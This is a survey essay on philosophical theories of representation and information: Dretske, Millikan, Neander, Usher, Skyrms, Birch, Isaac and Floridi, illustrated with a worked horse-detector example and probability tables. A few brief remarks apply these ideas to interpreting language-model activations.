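Critics have also asked where the asymmetry comes from. In an animal, R would be a pattern of brain activity, which a drug or an electrode could presumably produce whether or not horses could. Why should a cow be able to produce it only because horses can? The natural answer, that R means "horse" and the animal mistakes cows for horses, is circular because the dependence was supposed to explain what R means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories of this kind keep running into the same difficulty,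 and none has won general agreement.

### What a state is there to do

By the mid-1980s Dretske was relying more on functions. In "Misrepresentation" (1986) and *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state indicates that something is so when it carries that information, in the strict sense Dretske defined in 1981. Indication therefore cannot be false, but something can fail to perform a function it has. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin. In an example from Cummins, a fuel gauge connected to a tank full of water misrepresents the tank as full of fuel, because the gauge's function is to indicate fuel.

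Natural functions come from history. The heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood led natural selection to preserve hearts. Learning can similarly create functions within one lifetime. In Dretske's 1988 account, as Encyclopedia.pub summarizes it, brain states come to control action because they carry certain information, and they keep the function of carrying it even if they stop doing so.

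This account improves on the appeal to a learning period. Suppose cows sometimes turned R on during training, but only horses brought a reward. The reward would then explain why learning kept R, and that explanation would involve horses but not cows, even though both caused R.

Dretske saw, however, that a function can have more than one description. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the magnets steer the bacteria away from the surface, where the oxygen would kill them. Southern bacteria have their magnets reversed. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic, it swims to the surface and dies.

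The bacterium has made a mistake if the magnet's function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water. But if its function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, the magnet worked perfectly. Selection favoured both kinds of indication, because the magnet indicates the direction of oxygen-free water by indicating the direction of the field.

Dretske concluded that only more flexible creatures have states with definite contents. Suppose the bacterium also had a temperature sensor, and an internal state that either the magnet or the sensor could switch on. That state would not indicate the direction of the field, because it would sometimes be responding to temperature. It might still indicate "field or temperature". But if the creature could keep learning new cues, there would be no fixed list of cues for the state to indicate, and the best description of its lasting function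 would be indicating oxygen-free water.

Cummins objects that this argument doesn't depend on functions. Dretske rules out the magnetic field because the state wouldn't vary with it even in the best conditions, which is a reason based on correlation. The argument also doesn't help with the disjunction problem, since a state that responds to horses and cows through many different cues still responds to both. Dretske later seems to have given up learning as a general requirement for content, though he kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

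### Looking at the consumer

Ruth Millikan had already published a different account in 1984. She treats a representation as a message from a producer to a consumer, both of which may be parts of the same animal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the other beavers dive. In the past, diving in response to a slap helped beavers survive when danger was nearby, so the slap means that there is danger here now. Millikan asks what had to be true for the consumer's response to help, on the occasions that explain why such consumers still exist. As David Papineau explains in *Teleosemantics* (2016), the consumer's behaviour then determines the content.

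This account doesn't require certainty. A slap can mean danger even if many slaps are false alarms, as long as enough were right to make diving worthwhile. The account also has an answer to the distality problem. A frog gets its food from the fly it catches, not from the light the fly reflects, so the frog's state is about something outside its eye.

On this account, the horse detector R can mean different things in two animals even if every probability in the table is the same for both. In a foal, R might be a brain state that makes the foal run towards what it sees, and foals with this wiring might have survived because running took them back to the herd. R would then mean something like "horse", and it would be false when a cow triggered it at dusk. In a bird that nests on the ground, R might instead make the bird fly off, and this might have saved its ancestors from being trodden on.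 R would then mean something like "large animal nearby", and responding to a cow would not be an error, because cows tread on birds too.

Function theories therefore allow some error, but perhaps not enough. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) raises the possibility that nothing is really coloured, in which case colour experience would always be wrong, and in the same way each time. Mendelovici argues that Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all have trouble allowing for this because they base content on what a state tracks. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2014) replies that function theories can handle most such cases and that the rest are no objection.

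### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and usually gets a fly. According to Millikan, the state that triggers the snap means that there is frog food, because snapping was useful for getting food. Karen Neander, who later developed a theory closer to Dretske's, argues that it means there is something small, dark and moving. She reasons that selection can only favour sensitivities that an animal has, and a frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutritional value. If the frog snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet, it is in error according to Millikan but not according to Neander. Frogs can still make mistakes on Neander's account, since those with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch something as large as an experimenter's hand.

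Both philosophers accept the same facts about the frog and its ancestors. The frog's detector responded to small dark things, and this helped the frog catch them, feed on them, and survive to reproduce. Selection favoured the whole sequence, but each theory uses a different step to determine what the detector represents.

Fodor thought the problem went deeper, because he doubted that differential survival alone could distinguish between two descriptions of the same things. Suppose that all the flies in a pond are small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. Frogs that catch flies also catch small, dark, moving things, and they leave the same number of offspring whichever way we describe their prey. Yet Fodor observes in *Against Darwinism* that a mechanism selected for catching flies is not automatically one selected for catching "ambient black nuisances", even where the two are the same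 things. "Selected for" is sensitive to description in the way that "believes that" is, because replacing one description with another of the same thing can make a true claim false.

Defenders reply that their theories do determine which description is right. On Neander's theory, this depends on what the frog's visual system can respond to, and on Millikan's, it depends on what the response needs in order to succeed. But the answer a theory gives can still be strange. Paul Pietroski (1992) imagined creatures called kimu, which like the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to see it. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Millikan accepts that the kimu's state means "fewer snorf this way", although a kimu might not recognize a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Other philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, accept that in simple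 animals there is no fact about which description is right.

### Swampman

A thought experiment by Donald Davidson (1987) shows another problem with relying on history. By chance, particles collide and form Swampman, a perfect physical copy of Davidson. Swampman talks as Davidson does, and Davidson's friends can't tell them apart. But nothing selected or trained Swampman's brain, so if functions come from history, his brain states have no functions. The standard function theories therefore imply that he has no beliefs and sees nothing, and that what sounds like his conversation isn't about anything.

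Many people find this incredible. Millikan and Neander reply that intuition is a poor guide, since people in 1700 could naturally have supposed that water could exist without H₂O, and they would have been wrong. Papineau allows that Swampman might have beliefs, but says that the theory only describes what beliefs are in the actual world. Critics answer that this gives up the attempt to say what having a belief consists in. Others drop history from the definition of function. Bence Nanay, for instance, ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's brain states could then have content, but this definition has also drawn heavy criticism.

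Under the historical definition, a complete physical description of a system at one moment does not determine what its states mean. Two networks with identical activations could differ in content if they had come about in different ways. To show that a direction in a network means "true", a researcher would have to learn both what it correlates with and why training produced it.

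## 2000–2019: Content fixed by comparing probabilities

According to function theories, a state's content depends on its history. Around 2000, several philosophers and psychologists returned to probabilities instead and tried to repair Dretske's theory. They dropped the requirement that a state make its content certain. They compared candidate contents and held that a state means whichever one it tracks best, without setting a lower threshold such as 0.9. A state can track horses better than it tracks anything else and still occur sometimes when there is no horse, so it can be wrong.

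Many neuroscientists already reason in much this way. Following methods that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel introduced in 1959, they work out what a neuron in early vision represents by finding the stimulus most likely to make it respond strongly.

### What a state tracks best

The philosopher Chris Eliasmith proposed in 2000 that a neural state represents the set of causes with the "highest statistical dependence" on it across all stimulus conditions. An experimenter who knows the stimulus S can ask how probable the response R is, P(R|S), but the animal has only the response and needs the probability of the stimulus given that response, P(S|R). Eliasmith thought neuroscientists relied too much on P(R|S). He also required a causal link, mainly because two brain states with a common cause can depend strongly on each other even though neither represents the other.

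The psychologist Marius Usher developed a similar theory from mutual information. According to Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, whatever actually caused it this time. Artiga and Sebastián state the theory as two conditions. R represents S if and only if:

- P(R|S) is higher than P(R|S′) for every rival object S′, and
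- P(S|R) is higher than P(S|R′) for every rival state R′.

The first condition selects an object for the state, and the second selects a state for the object. Suppose an animal has one neural state that responds to mammals and another that responds mostly to dogs. Dogs might be the best trigger for both. But a dog is more probable when the dog state is active than when the mammal state is, so only the dog state represents dogs. Sebastián and Artiga treat the two conditions as one theory in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, though they acknowledge that Usher may have meant the conditions to fix two different kinds of content.

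For the horse detector, the relevant numbers are:

| Candidate S | P(R given S) | P(S given R) | log₂ of P(S given R)/P(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.17 |
| Cow at dusk | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Horse or cow at dusk | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

R now means "horse". Horses turn it on more reliably than anything else in the table, and a horse is far more probable when the detector is on (0.9) than when it is off (0.07). A cow that turns R on at dusk therefore causes an error. The disjunction is ruled out because its 0.8 is an average of 0.9 and 0.4, weighted by how common each animal is, and an average can't exceed the larger of the numbers averaged.

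This reverses the earlier result, in which R carried more mutual information about whether either animal was present than about whether a horse was. Mutual information averages over R's being on and off. Usher instead compares how much R's being on indicates about each candidate (the last column of the table), which is 1.17 bits for "horse" and 1 bit for the disjunction.

The theory also allows frequent errors. Suppose cows at dusk become common in the field and horses rare, so that their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. When R comes on, the probability of a horse is only 0.36, so R is wrong 64% of the time. It still means "horse", because horses turn it on more reliably than cows at dusk do. Usher (2004) discusses a similar case in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, that of a vulnerable animal whose danger signals are mostly false alarms.

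Averaging also creates a difficulty. The 0.9 for horses is an average over near and far horses. If R comes on for 99 in 100 nearby horses, "nearby horse" scores higher than "horse", so the theory needs a rule about which candidates to compare. Robert Rupert, who proposed a related theory in 1999, considered only natural kinds, which he understood broadly as the kinds that are useful in successful sciences. This would presumably exclude nearby horses. On Rupert's theory, which uses only the first condition, a term in the mind's internal language refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it.

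Usher presents the statistical approach as an alternative to explaining content by functions. Usher argues that errors come from ordinary noise in brain processing and needn't involve a malfunction, and that content doesn't depend on history. In experiments Usher describes, monkeys learned to sort pictures into cats and dogs and then by another feature, such as long legs. Some cells that had responded to cats came to respond to long-legged animals. Usher holds that these cells now represent long-legged animals, whereas a theory based on history probably implies that they still represent cats. Usher also holds that Swampman, an accidental copy of a person, means water by "water" if he can identify water as well as anyone else.

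### A list of changes in probability

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied signalling games, simple models in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver responds. Natural selection or trial and error can establish a code in these games without either party intending anything. Skyrms therefore rejected Grice's distinction and held that "all meaning is natural meaning".

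Skyrms defined a signal's informational content as a list, or vector, of the changes it makes to the probability of each state of the world. The entry for state S is log₂[P(S|R)/P(S)]. It is positive if the signal makes S more probable, negative if it makes S less probable, and 0 if it makes no difference. For the detector's on state, the vector over horse, cow at dusk and neither is

⟨1.17, 0, −∞⟩.

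R more than doubles the probability of a horse, leaves the probability of a cow unchanged and rules out an empty field. The average of the entries, weighted by their probabilities given R, is 0.9 × 1.17 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.05 bits. The empty field contributes nothing because its probability is now 0. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

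The vector when R is off is ⟨−2.58, 0, 0.74⟩, with an average of 0.44 bits. Since R is on 40% of the time, the weighted average of the two states is 0.69 bits, which is the mutual information between R and the field. The vectors contain details that these averages omit. For example, swapping the detector's on and off states would swap their vectors but leave the mutual information unchanged.

Skyrms took a signal's propositional content to be the disjunction of all the states it doesn't rule out, which turns a vector into something that can be true or false. R's content is "horse or cow at dusk", which includes the cow at dusk even though R doesn't make it any more probable. When R is off, it rules nothing out and so has no substantive content.

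Birch shows in *Propositional content in signalling systems* that no signal can be false on this rule. A false signal would have to rule out some state and also occur in that state. But Skyrms identified probabilities with frequencies, so a signal that rules out a state never occurs in it. Skyrms's theory therefore has the same problem with error as Dretske's.

A simple alternative is to take only the largest positive entry in the vector. Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, proposes a rule of this kind, on which a signal means the event whose surprise it reduces most. R then means "horse" again. The rule ranks the candidates in the same order as Usher's first condition, with the same ties, because P(S|R)/P(S) always equals P(R|S)/P(R).

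### What a signal would mean under ideal conditions

Birch's repair keeps Skyrms's rule but applies it to a different situation. The alternative of treating a probability of 0.01 as close enough to 0 would mean giving up Dretske's xerox principle, on which information passes along a chain. Birch also doubted that appealing to functions would help. An animal that deceives another may be functioning properly, so its false signal isn't a malfunction. And since real signals almost never rule anything out completely, selection can hardly have favoured a signal for doing so.

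Birch instead asks what information the signal would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium. At an equilibrium, evolution no longer changes the mix of strategies in a population. At a separating equilibrium, each state of the world also has its own signal, which senders use if and only if they observe that state. Vervet monkeys, for instance, sometimes give their leopard alarm when they see a cheetah. If monkeys at the nearest separating equilibrium would give that alarm only for leopards, then it already means "leopard" and is false when a cheetah prompts it.

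Birch applies the idea to a model in which an animal is either needy or healthy and can signal for help. Suppose needy animals always signal and healthy ones signal half the time. If only needy animals signal at the nearest separating equilibrium, the signal means that the sender is needy, and a healthy animal that signals is signaling falsely.

The "nearest" equilibrium could be the one that requires the smallest change in the population or the least time to evolve, among other things. When these criteria give different results, Birch thinks there may be no fact about which equilibrium is nearest. For models that have no separating equilibrium, Birch looks for the smallest change to the model that would create one.

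In the horse detector example, what R means also depends on which states the modeller chooses. If the states of the field are "horse" and "no horse", R would come on only for horses at the nearest separating equilibrium, so it means "horse". If they are "animal" and "no animal", it means "animal". If they are "horse", "cow" and "empty", there is no separating equilibrium, because the detector has only two signals, on and off. Birch acknowledges that choosing the relevant states can be a serious challenge outside simple models.

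### Content without true or false

Isaac (2017) thinks the vectors are already content and don't need converting into propositions. *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* traces the measure to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, where the aim was to find out what messages meant. Isaac argues that if a signal's content is what someone can learn about the world from it, a complete list of the changes it makes to probabilities is a good candidate for that content. Unlike mutual information, the list also gives meaning a direction, since smoke means a change in the probabilities but that change doesn't mean smoke.

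Vectors also allow for degrees of similarity in meaning. Dark clouds and low air pressure change probabilities in similar ways, so their vectors are close together. Isaac's main evidence comes from John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who counted which words occur near each other in a large body of text and used the counts to represent each word as a vector. They tested many versions of these vectors on tasks such as choosing synonyms in an English exam. The best version used the same log ratios as Skyrms, but with every negative entry set to 0.

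The ratios did worst when they included the negative entries. Isaac attributes this to limited data, because word pairs that happen to be missing from a text get large negative scores. That is plausible, but it means the experiment supports a modified version of the theory. Isaac also accepts that the vectors capture only what words indicate about other words, not what they conventionally mean about the world.

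On this view, R doesn't make an error when a cow turns it on at dusk. R's content is that a horse has become more probable, which is true given how often horses and R occur together, even when the animal is a cow. Isaac suggests that errors might arise if the probabilities change. In the field where cows outnumber horses, R's vector is ⟨1.85, 0.68, −∞⟩, so the old vector would give the wrong changes in probability. But Isaac leaves this for future work, and R's response to a cow at dusk would still not count as an error in a field where the probabilities stay the same.

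### Bees and droneflies

In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián raise four objections to theories that rely only on information, mostly aimed at Usher's two conditions. Their objection about error uses the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee. Suppose that, of the bees and droneflies a predator meets, 40% are bees and 60% are droneflies, and that one of the predator's internal states turns on for 60% of each kind. Then 60% of the insects that turn the state on are droneflies.

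Artiga and Sebastián think the state nevertheless means "bee", or something like "dangerous animal", because that explains why the predator leaves the insect alone. But bees and droneflies trigger the state equally often, so neither satisfies the first condition. If bees evolved to look slightly less like typical bees, droneflies would become the better trigger and the state would mean "dronefly".

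The theory fails when the wrong object triggers the state at least as reliably as the right one, regardless of how many errors occur. In the field with more cows than horses, R was wrong even more often but still meant "horse". Artiga and Sebastián also object that content shouldn't depend on how common things are, since killing some bees shouldn't change what an animal's state means. This is a fair objection to the second condition, which can give different results as frequencies change. It is weaker against the first, because the state responds to 60% of bees however many there are.

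A defender could accept that the state means "dronefly". Rupert seems to suggest a similar reply for a female animal whose mate-choosing state responds better to males of another species. But the defender would then struggle to explain why the predator avoids harmless food. The defender could instead say that the state means "bee-looking thing". This might be right for a simple predator, but people can think about bees as such, even if most of the insects they take for bees are droneflies.

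Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that a belief R can be false even if its content is simply whatever it positively correlates with. But R correlates positively with both "horse" and "horse or cow at dusk", so positive correlation doesn't settle which it means. They identify circumstances in which natural selection would lead organisms to form the belief with the narrower content.

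### The nearest cause

The distality problem is that a state correlates with every link in the causal chain from an object to the state. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of cells in the brain's face area that respond to faces. A face affects these cells only through earlier stages, such as activity in the thalamus. If the cells represent whatever they depend on most, they will tend to represent that activity rather than the face. Excluding other brain states as possible contents would still leave candidates such as "face-looking thing".

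The problem is general because, by the data-processing inequality, a state can't carry more information about an object than about the stage between them. The lamp connected to the horse detector lights on 80% of the occasions when R is on, but for only 72% of horses, because R misses some of them. By the first condition, the lamp represents R. By the same reasoning, a truth direction in a language model would represent earlier activations or the input words rather than Paris.

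Eliasmith anticipated this and added the condition that what a state represents must not "fall under the computational description" of the system, which would exclude earlier brain states. Artiga and Sebastián object that computations operate on representations, so applying the condition requires already knowing which states represent what. The condition also doesn't exclude things outside the brain, such as light reaching the eye. And it excludes too much, since some brain states do seem to represent others, as when a person believes that they are seeing red. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds has a similar problem. If light counts as a natural kind, it still isn't excluded, and if it doesn't, no state could represent it.

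The philosopher Rosa Cao gives a better reply in a comment on Sebastián and Artiga's *Information and Metacognition*. People recognize an object from many angles and in different lighting, and each view produces different activity in the early visual system. Suppose a horse facing left produces pattern A in the eye, a horse facing right produces pattern B, and both patterns lead to the same later state. The later state predicts a horse better than it predicts either pattern.

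This reply answers the objection if A and B are separate candidates. But "A or B" matches the later state at least as well as the horse does. To exclude "A or B", a theory would need a reason to count horses seen from either side as one thing but the two patterns as two. The reply also works better for P(S|R) than for P(R|S), because pattern A alone may make the later state at least as probable as a horse does.

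Solving the disjunction and distality problems together is harder still. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober consider eight basic rules for deriving content from probabilities and causes, along with 240 combinations of them. A rule passes their lenient test for a problem if it gives the right answer for at least one possible set of probabilities. Some rules can yield "horse" rather than "horse or cow", and others can yield the horse rather than the pattern it produces in the eye, but none can do both.

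This is difficult because neither conditional probability can favour "horse" over every rival. Choosing the candidate with the highest P(R|S) can favour "horse" over "horse or cow", but never over the horse's nearest effect in the causal chain. Choosing the candidate with the highest P(S|R) can favour "horse" over a rare pattern in the eye if horses are common enough, but never over "horse or cow", because a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts.

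### Ambiguous and duplicate states

Usher's conditions allow each state only one content and each content only one state. Artiga and Sebastián argue that both limits are unrealistic. The eye has three types of colour receptor, so two different mixtures of light can have the same effect on them. A visual state that responds to both mixtures seems to represent either one. But if one mixture is even slightly more likely to trigger the state, Usher's first condition makes that mixture the state's only content, however common the other mixture is.

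Similarly, an infant might follow an object behind a screen using both sight and sound. Psychologists have proposed that getting the same information from two senses helps infants perceive the object's path. If the visual state makes the path more probable than the auditory state does, the second condition implies that only the visual state represents it. Yet experiments should settle whether two states represent the same thing.

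Rupert suggested that a state has a disjunctive content if two or more kinds trigger it about equally often and all other kinds trigger it much less often. A similar change to the second condition would let two states share a content. However, bees and droneflies trigger the predator's state equally often, so under his suggestion it would mean "bee or dronefly" and neither insect would cause an error. The probabilities don't distinguish an ambiguous state from one that is regularly mistaken.

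Cao points out that vectors avoid the original limits. A vector can record raised probabilities for several things at once, including objects and earlier brain states, and two states can have similar vectors. But a state then no longer has a single content that it can get wrong.

### Which states represent at all

Artiga and Sebastián's final objection is that these theories specify what a state represents if it represents anything, but not whether it does. Everything with causes or effects carries some information about them. If the horse detector were only a patch of paint that did nothing, its vector would be the same.

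Isaac accepts this result. He holds that every event in a system of stable correlations has content, and that the world contained such content before any organism used it. On his view, the distinction between signs and what they are signs of makes sense only when organisms detect some events and respond to others. His view is consistent, but it makes "representation" apply to the patch of paint as much as to a belief.

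A narrower answer could appeal to how a system uses the state. Eliasmith (2005) holds that content depends partly on neural decoders, which determine how later processing transforms the state, and nothing processes the paint's colour further. Artiga and Sebastián are sympathetic to adding such functions or roles, but they warn that the addition could make the original theory unnecessary. If a state correlates best with activity in the eye but its function is to represent a face, the function fixes the content, not the strongest correlation.

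## 2003–2026: Floridi's definition of information as true content

Dretske, Usher and Skyrms tried to derive meaning from probabilities. The philosopher Luciano Floridi instead starts with data that already mean something, and has argued since 2003 that they count as information only if they are true. Most of his critics have attacked this truth requirement. But the definition also takes meaning for granted, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what an internal state represents.

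### From a difference to a true message

Floridi is concerned with factual content of the kind people find in encyclopaedias, databases and websites, which is there whether or not anyone is reading it. In *From Data to Semantic Information* (2003), he builds up his definition in four steps. Something is semantic information if and only if:

1. it consists of one or more data,
2. the data are well formed,
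3. the well-formed data are meaningful, and
4. the meaningful data are truthful.

A datum is a difference, which Floridi writes as x ≠ y. A black dot on white paper is a datum, but only together with the paper, because a difference is between two things. Silence can also be a datum. In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (2005), Floridi's example is his wife not answering a question. Her silence may mean yes, but only if she could have answered differently. The raven in Edgar Allan Poe's poem answers every question with "nevermore", so its listeners learn nothing from the answer.

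Data are well formed if they follow the rules of some code or language, and meaningful if they have a meaning in it. Data that meet the first three conditions are semantic content. Many textbooks on information systems define information this way, as data plus meaning. Floridi's fourth condition excludes false content, which he calls misinformation and doesn't regard as a kind of information. He prefers "truthful" to "true" because a map can be accurate without being a sentence.

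The truth requirement makes being informed resemble knowing. Floridi's *In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information* (2007) writes this requirement as Iₐp → p, which means that if an agent a is informed that p, then p is true. But being informed requires less than knowing. A student who can recite a theorem without understanding why it holds is informed of it but doesn't know it. If the supposed theorem is false, the student is misinformed.

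### Whether false information is information

Floridi tried to turn Dretske's comparison of false information to decoy ducks into an argument, starting with possible objections. Suppose exactly two guests are coming to dinner and one is vegetarian, but someone tells the cook that three are coming and one is vegetarian. The message contains a truth, implies another (that more than one guest is coming), and may lead the cook to make enough food. Floridi replies that only the true part and the true consequence are information, and that if the cook makes enough food, it is by luck.

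Fresco, McGivern and Ghose (2017), in *Information, veridicality, and inferential knowledge*, argue that people can gain knowledge by inference from false information. The cook might be an example, since he seems to know that a table for six is big enough even though he inferred it from a false report that three guests were coming. De Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited*, objects that some useful falsehoods have no true part to extract. The ideal gas model matches no actual gas, yet physicists couldn't keep a true part of it and discard the rest. Floridi could answer that the information is the claim that real gases behave almost like the model under certain conditions, which is true but isn't part of the model.

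Floridi's first positive argument is a test of how the word "false" works. The phrase "male constable" can be split into two claims, that someone is male and that he is a constable. "False constable" can't be split this way, because a false constable isn't a constable. Floridi thinks "false information" can't be split either, so on his view it is a mistake to describe "the earth has two moons" as information about the earth's moons that is also false.

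Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, reply that "false testimony" does split into "false" and "testimony", since false testimony is still testimony. In their view, the test excludes false information only for people who already believe that "the earth has two moons" isn't information. Lundgren (2017), in *Does Semantic Information Need to Be Truthful?*, adds that a false alarm is still an alarm. A jury that hears two witnesses contradict each other has information from both and must decide which is true. People also treat a weather forecast as information before they know whether it is correct.

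These examples show that ordinary usage is divided. People say that secret services spread false information, and they also say that anyone who has the information that p knows that p. Floridi dismisses talk of false information, arguing that everyday usage may be too loose to guide a definition. This is reasonable, but it weakens his own test, which also relies on how a phrase sounds.

### The copyist's mistake

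Floridi hoped that his 2007 argument would be conclusive. He assumes that informative content is never negative, that the contents of different items add up, and that anything with no informative content isn't information. He then rules out, in turn, tautologies, contradictions, and sets of sentences that contradict each other. That leaves sentences that could be true or false, and he uses an example to exclude the false ones. The last manuscript of an ancient work contains the true sentence "Sextus Empiricus died in 201 AD, when Simplicius went to Rome", but a copyist writes that Sextus was alive in 201, when Simplicius went to Alexandria. Floridi argues that if falsehoods were information, no information would have been lost in the copying.

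*Reconsidering the Second Argument on the Veridicality Thesis* finds a gap in this last step. Suppose a library holds 10 units of informative content, and the true sentence would bring it to 14, while the copyist's false one brings it to 11. The library has 3 fewer units than it would have had with the true sentence, but the false sentence has still added 1. To show that adding a falsehood reduces the total, Floridi would have to give it negative content, which his first assumption rules out. He could stipulate that falsehoods have no content, but that is what he set out to prove. The argument therefore excludes contradictions and inconsistent sets from information, but not ordinary falsehoods.

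The philosopher Sebastian Sequoiah-Grayson has defended Floridi against earlier critics, one of whom pointed out that false theories, such as the theory of phlogiston, can be scientifically productive. As de Medeiros recounts, Sequoiah-Grayson replied that Floridi was explaining one notion of information and that the critics assumed a wider one. He also argued that Floridi's theory captures the basic intuition that a message can be informative only if things could have been otherwise. This intuition supports excluding tautologies and contradictions, but not the false statement "the earth has two moons", since the earth could have had two.

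Lundgren's solution separates being information from being informative. A false message is information, but how informative it is can depend on its truth, and a contradiction can be information without informing anyone. Lundgren also presents a paradox for Floridi, the sentence "This is not semantic information". If it is true, it meets all four conditions and so is information, which makes it false. If it is false, it fails the fourth condition and so isn't information, which makes it true. Lundgren doesn't consider this a decisive refutation, but thinks that any way of resolving it has a drawback.

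Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Lundgren uses "semantic information" for what Floridi calls "semantic content", and keeps Floridi's notion as "veridical semantic information". Both can say that a witness's false testimony is meaningful.

### Measuring distance from the truth

A year after the definition, Floridi published a measure of informativeness meant to avoid the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox, in which contradictions have the most content. He replaced probability with distance from the actual situation. If nine people are in a library, "there are ten people in the library" and "there are fifty" are both false, but the first is much closer. "There are nine or ten people" and "there is someone" are both true, and again the first is closer.

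Floridi calls this distance the discrepancy, ϑ, and gives it a negative sign for false messages and a positive one for true messages. A complete and accurate description has ϑ = 0. A tautology, which fits every situation, has ϑ = +1, and a contradiction, which fits none, has ϑ = −1. Everything else should fall strictly between these values. For a false message,

ϑ = −e/l,

where l is the number of basic claims in the message and e is the number that are wrong. Floridi calls this inaccuracy. For a true message that leaves something open,

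ϑ = n/sˡ,

where n is the number of situations the message fits and sˡ is the number of possible situations. Floridi calls this vacuity. The degree of informativeness is then

ι = 1 − ϑ².

In the census world with 64 states, s is 2 and l is 6. Suppose a is a young man, b a young woman and c an old man.

| Message | ϑ | ι |
|---|---|---|
| The complete, correct description | 0 | 1 |
| a is male and young, and b is female and young | 4/64 = 0.06 | 0.996 |
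| a is male | 32/64 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| At least one of the three is male | 56/64 = 0.875 | 0.23 |
| a is male or a is not male | 1 | 0 |
| A full description with one of six claims wrong | −1/6 = −0.17 | 0.97 |
| A full description with three of six claims wrong | −3/6 = −0.5 | 0.75 |
| A contradiction | −1 | 0 |

A full description with one mistake scores 0.97, more than the true sentence "a is male". Floridi accepts this, because a falsehood that is nearly right may be more useful than a vague truth. But only "a is male" counts as information under his definition. De Medeiros objects that nothing in the formula marks this boundary. The formula scores true and false messages on the same scale, and the definition then excludes the false ones by a separate rule. This supports Lundgren's separation, since false messages can be informative by Floridi's own measure. Gustavo Cevolani (2014) compares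 several such measures in *Strongly Semantic Information as Information About the Truth* and prefers one based on partial truth, the amount of information about the truth that a statement conveys.

Floridi wanted the first steps away from the truth to reduce informativeness more than later ones, but the square in ι = 1 − ϑ² has the reverse effect. The first mistake in a full description lowers ι by 0.03, and the sixth lowers it by 0.31. Floridi's second quantity does have the property he wanted. It is calculated by dividing the area under the curve of ι between 0 and ϑ by the area between 0 and 1 (which is 2/3), then subtracting the result from 1. On this scale "a is male" carries only 0.31 of the maximum, although its degree of informativeness is 0.75. The two figures measure different things, so anyone who claims to say "how much information" a message carries has to specify which one they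 are using.

### Whether the paradox is gone

Floridi keeps Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure cont, which reflects how many states a sentence rules out, but reinterprets it as the quantity of uninterpreted data in a message. He applies it only to messages that aren't already known to be necessarily true or false. Contradictions then have no cont value, and their informativeness is 0.

Coghill argues that the formulas don't deliver this result. A contradiction affirms and denies the same thing, so at least one of its claims is true. A message that describes b and c correctly but says that a is both male and female makes six claims, five of them true, so the formula for inaccuracy gives it ϑ = −1/6 and an informativeness of 0.97. Floridi can reply that he assigns −1 to every contradiction directly and uses the formula only for falsehoods that could have been true. That reply is consistent with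 his paper, but it means he stipulates the solution to the paradox instead of deriving it.

Coghill's other objection is harder to answer. A full description whose six claims are all false has e/l = 6/6, so ϑ = −1 and its informativeness is 0, the same as a contradiction's. Yet that description could have been true, so the formula violates Floridi's own condition that such messages have a discrepancy strictly between −1 and 0.

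Coghill proposes a replacement in which the degrees to which a message informs, misinforms and leaves its audience uninformed add up to 1. Tautologies and contradictions score 0, as Floridi wanted, but every message scores the same as its negation. The negation of the complete truth therefore scores 1, although in the census world it fits all 63 wrong states and excludes only the right one. Coghill defends this with the puzzle of two guards, one of whom always lies. Someone who knows which guard lies can indeed learn as much from the lie as from the truth, but only by relying on that knowledge, which isn't in the message.

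### The definition applied to a detector

The horse detector's internal state R comes on for horses and sometimes for cows at dusk. If R means "horse", then under Floridi's definition it is semantic information when there is a horse and false content when there is only a cow. If R means "horse or cow at dusk", it is semantic information every time it comes on. The definition separates R's true signals from its false ones once R's meaning is settled, but it gives no reason to prefer either meaning.

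One could use the 2004 measure in reverse, to choose the meaning that makes R most informative on average, though Floridi does not propose this. Suppose the three possible situations are horse, cow at dusk and neither. When R is on, "horse" is exactly right nine times in ten, scoring 1, and wrong the tenth time, scoring 0 because its only claim is false, so it averages 0.9. "Horse or cow at dusk" is always right, but it fits two of the three situations, so ϑ is 2/3 and it scores 0.56. Under this rule, R would mean "horse". But in a field where cows outnumber horses and only 36% of R's signals come from horses, "horse" would average 0.36 and "cow at dusk" 0.64, so R would mean "cow at dusk". R's meaning would therefore depend on how many cows there are.

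The measure also needs a particular situation to compare a message with. De Medeiros uses the sentence "The present King of France is bald" to show that this situation isn't always obvious, since there is no king for the sentence to describe. The difficulty is more basic for a detector, because nobody can calculate R's discrepancy without first deciding whether R is about the animal in the field or the light reaching the detector. This is the distality problem again.

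Scarantino and Piccinini drop the truth requirement even for natural information. On their view, a signal carries natural information about something if that thing is more probable with the signal than without it. A doorbell's ring carries information about a visitor even when a child has rung it and run away, because a ring still makes a visitor more probable. They agree with Floridi that the ring can't carry the information that a visitor is there unless one is, but they think it can carry the information that a visitor is probably there.

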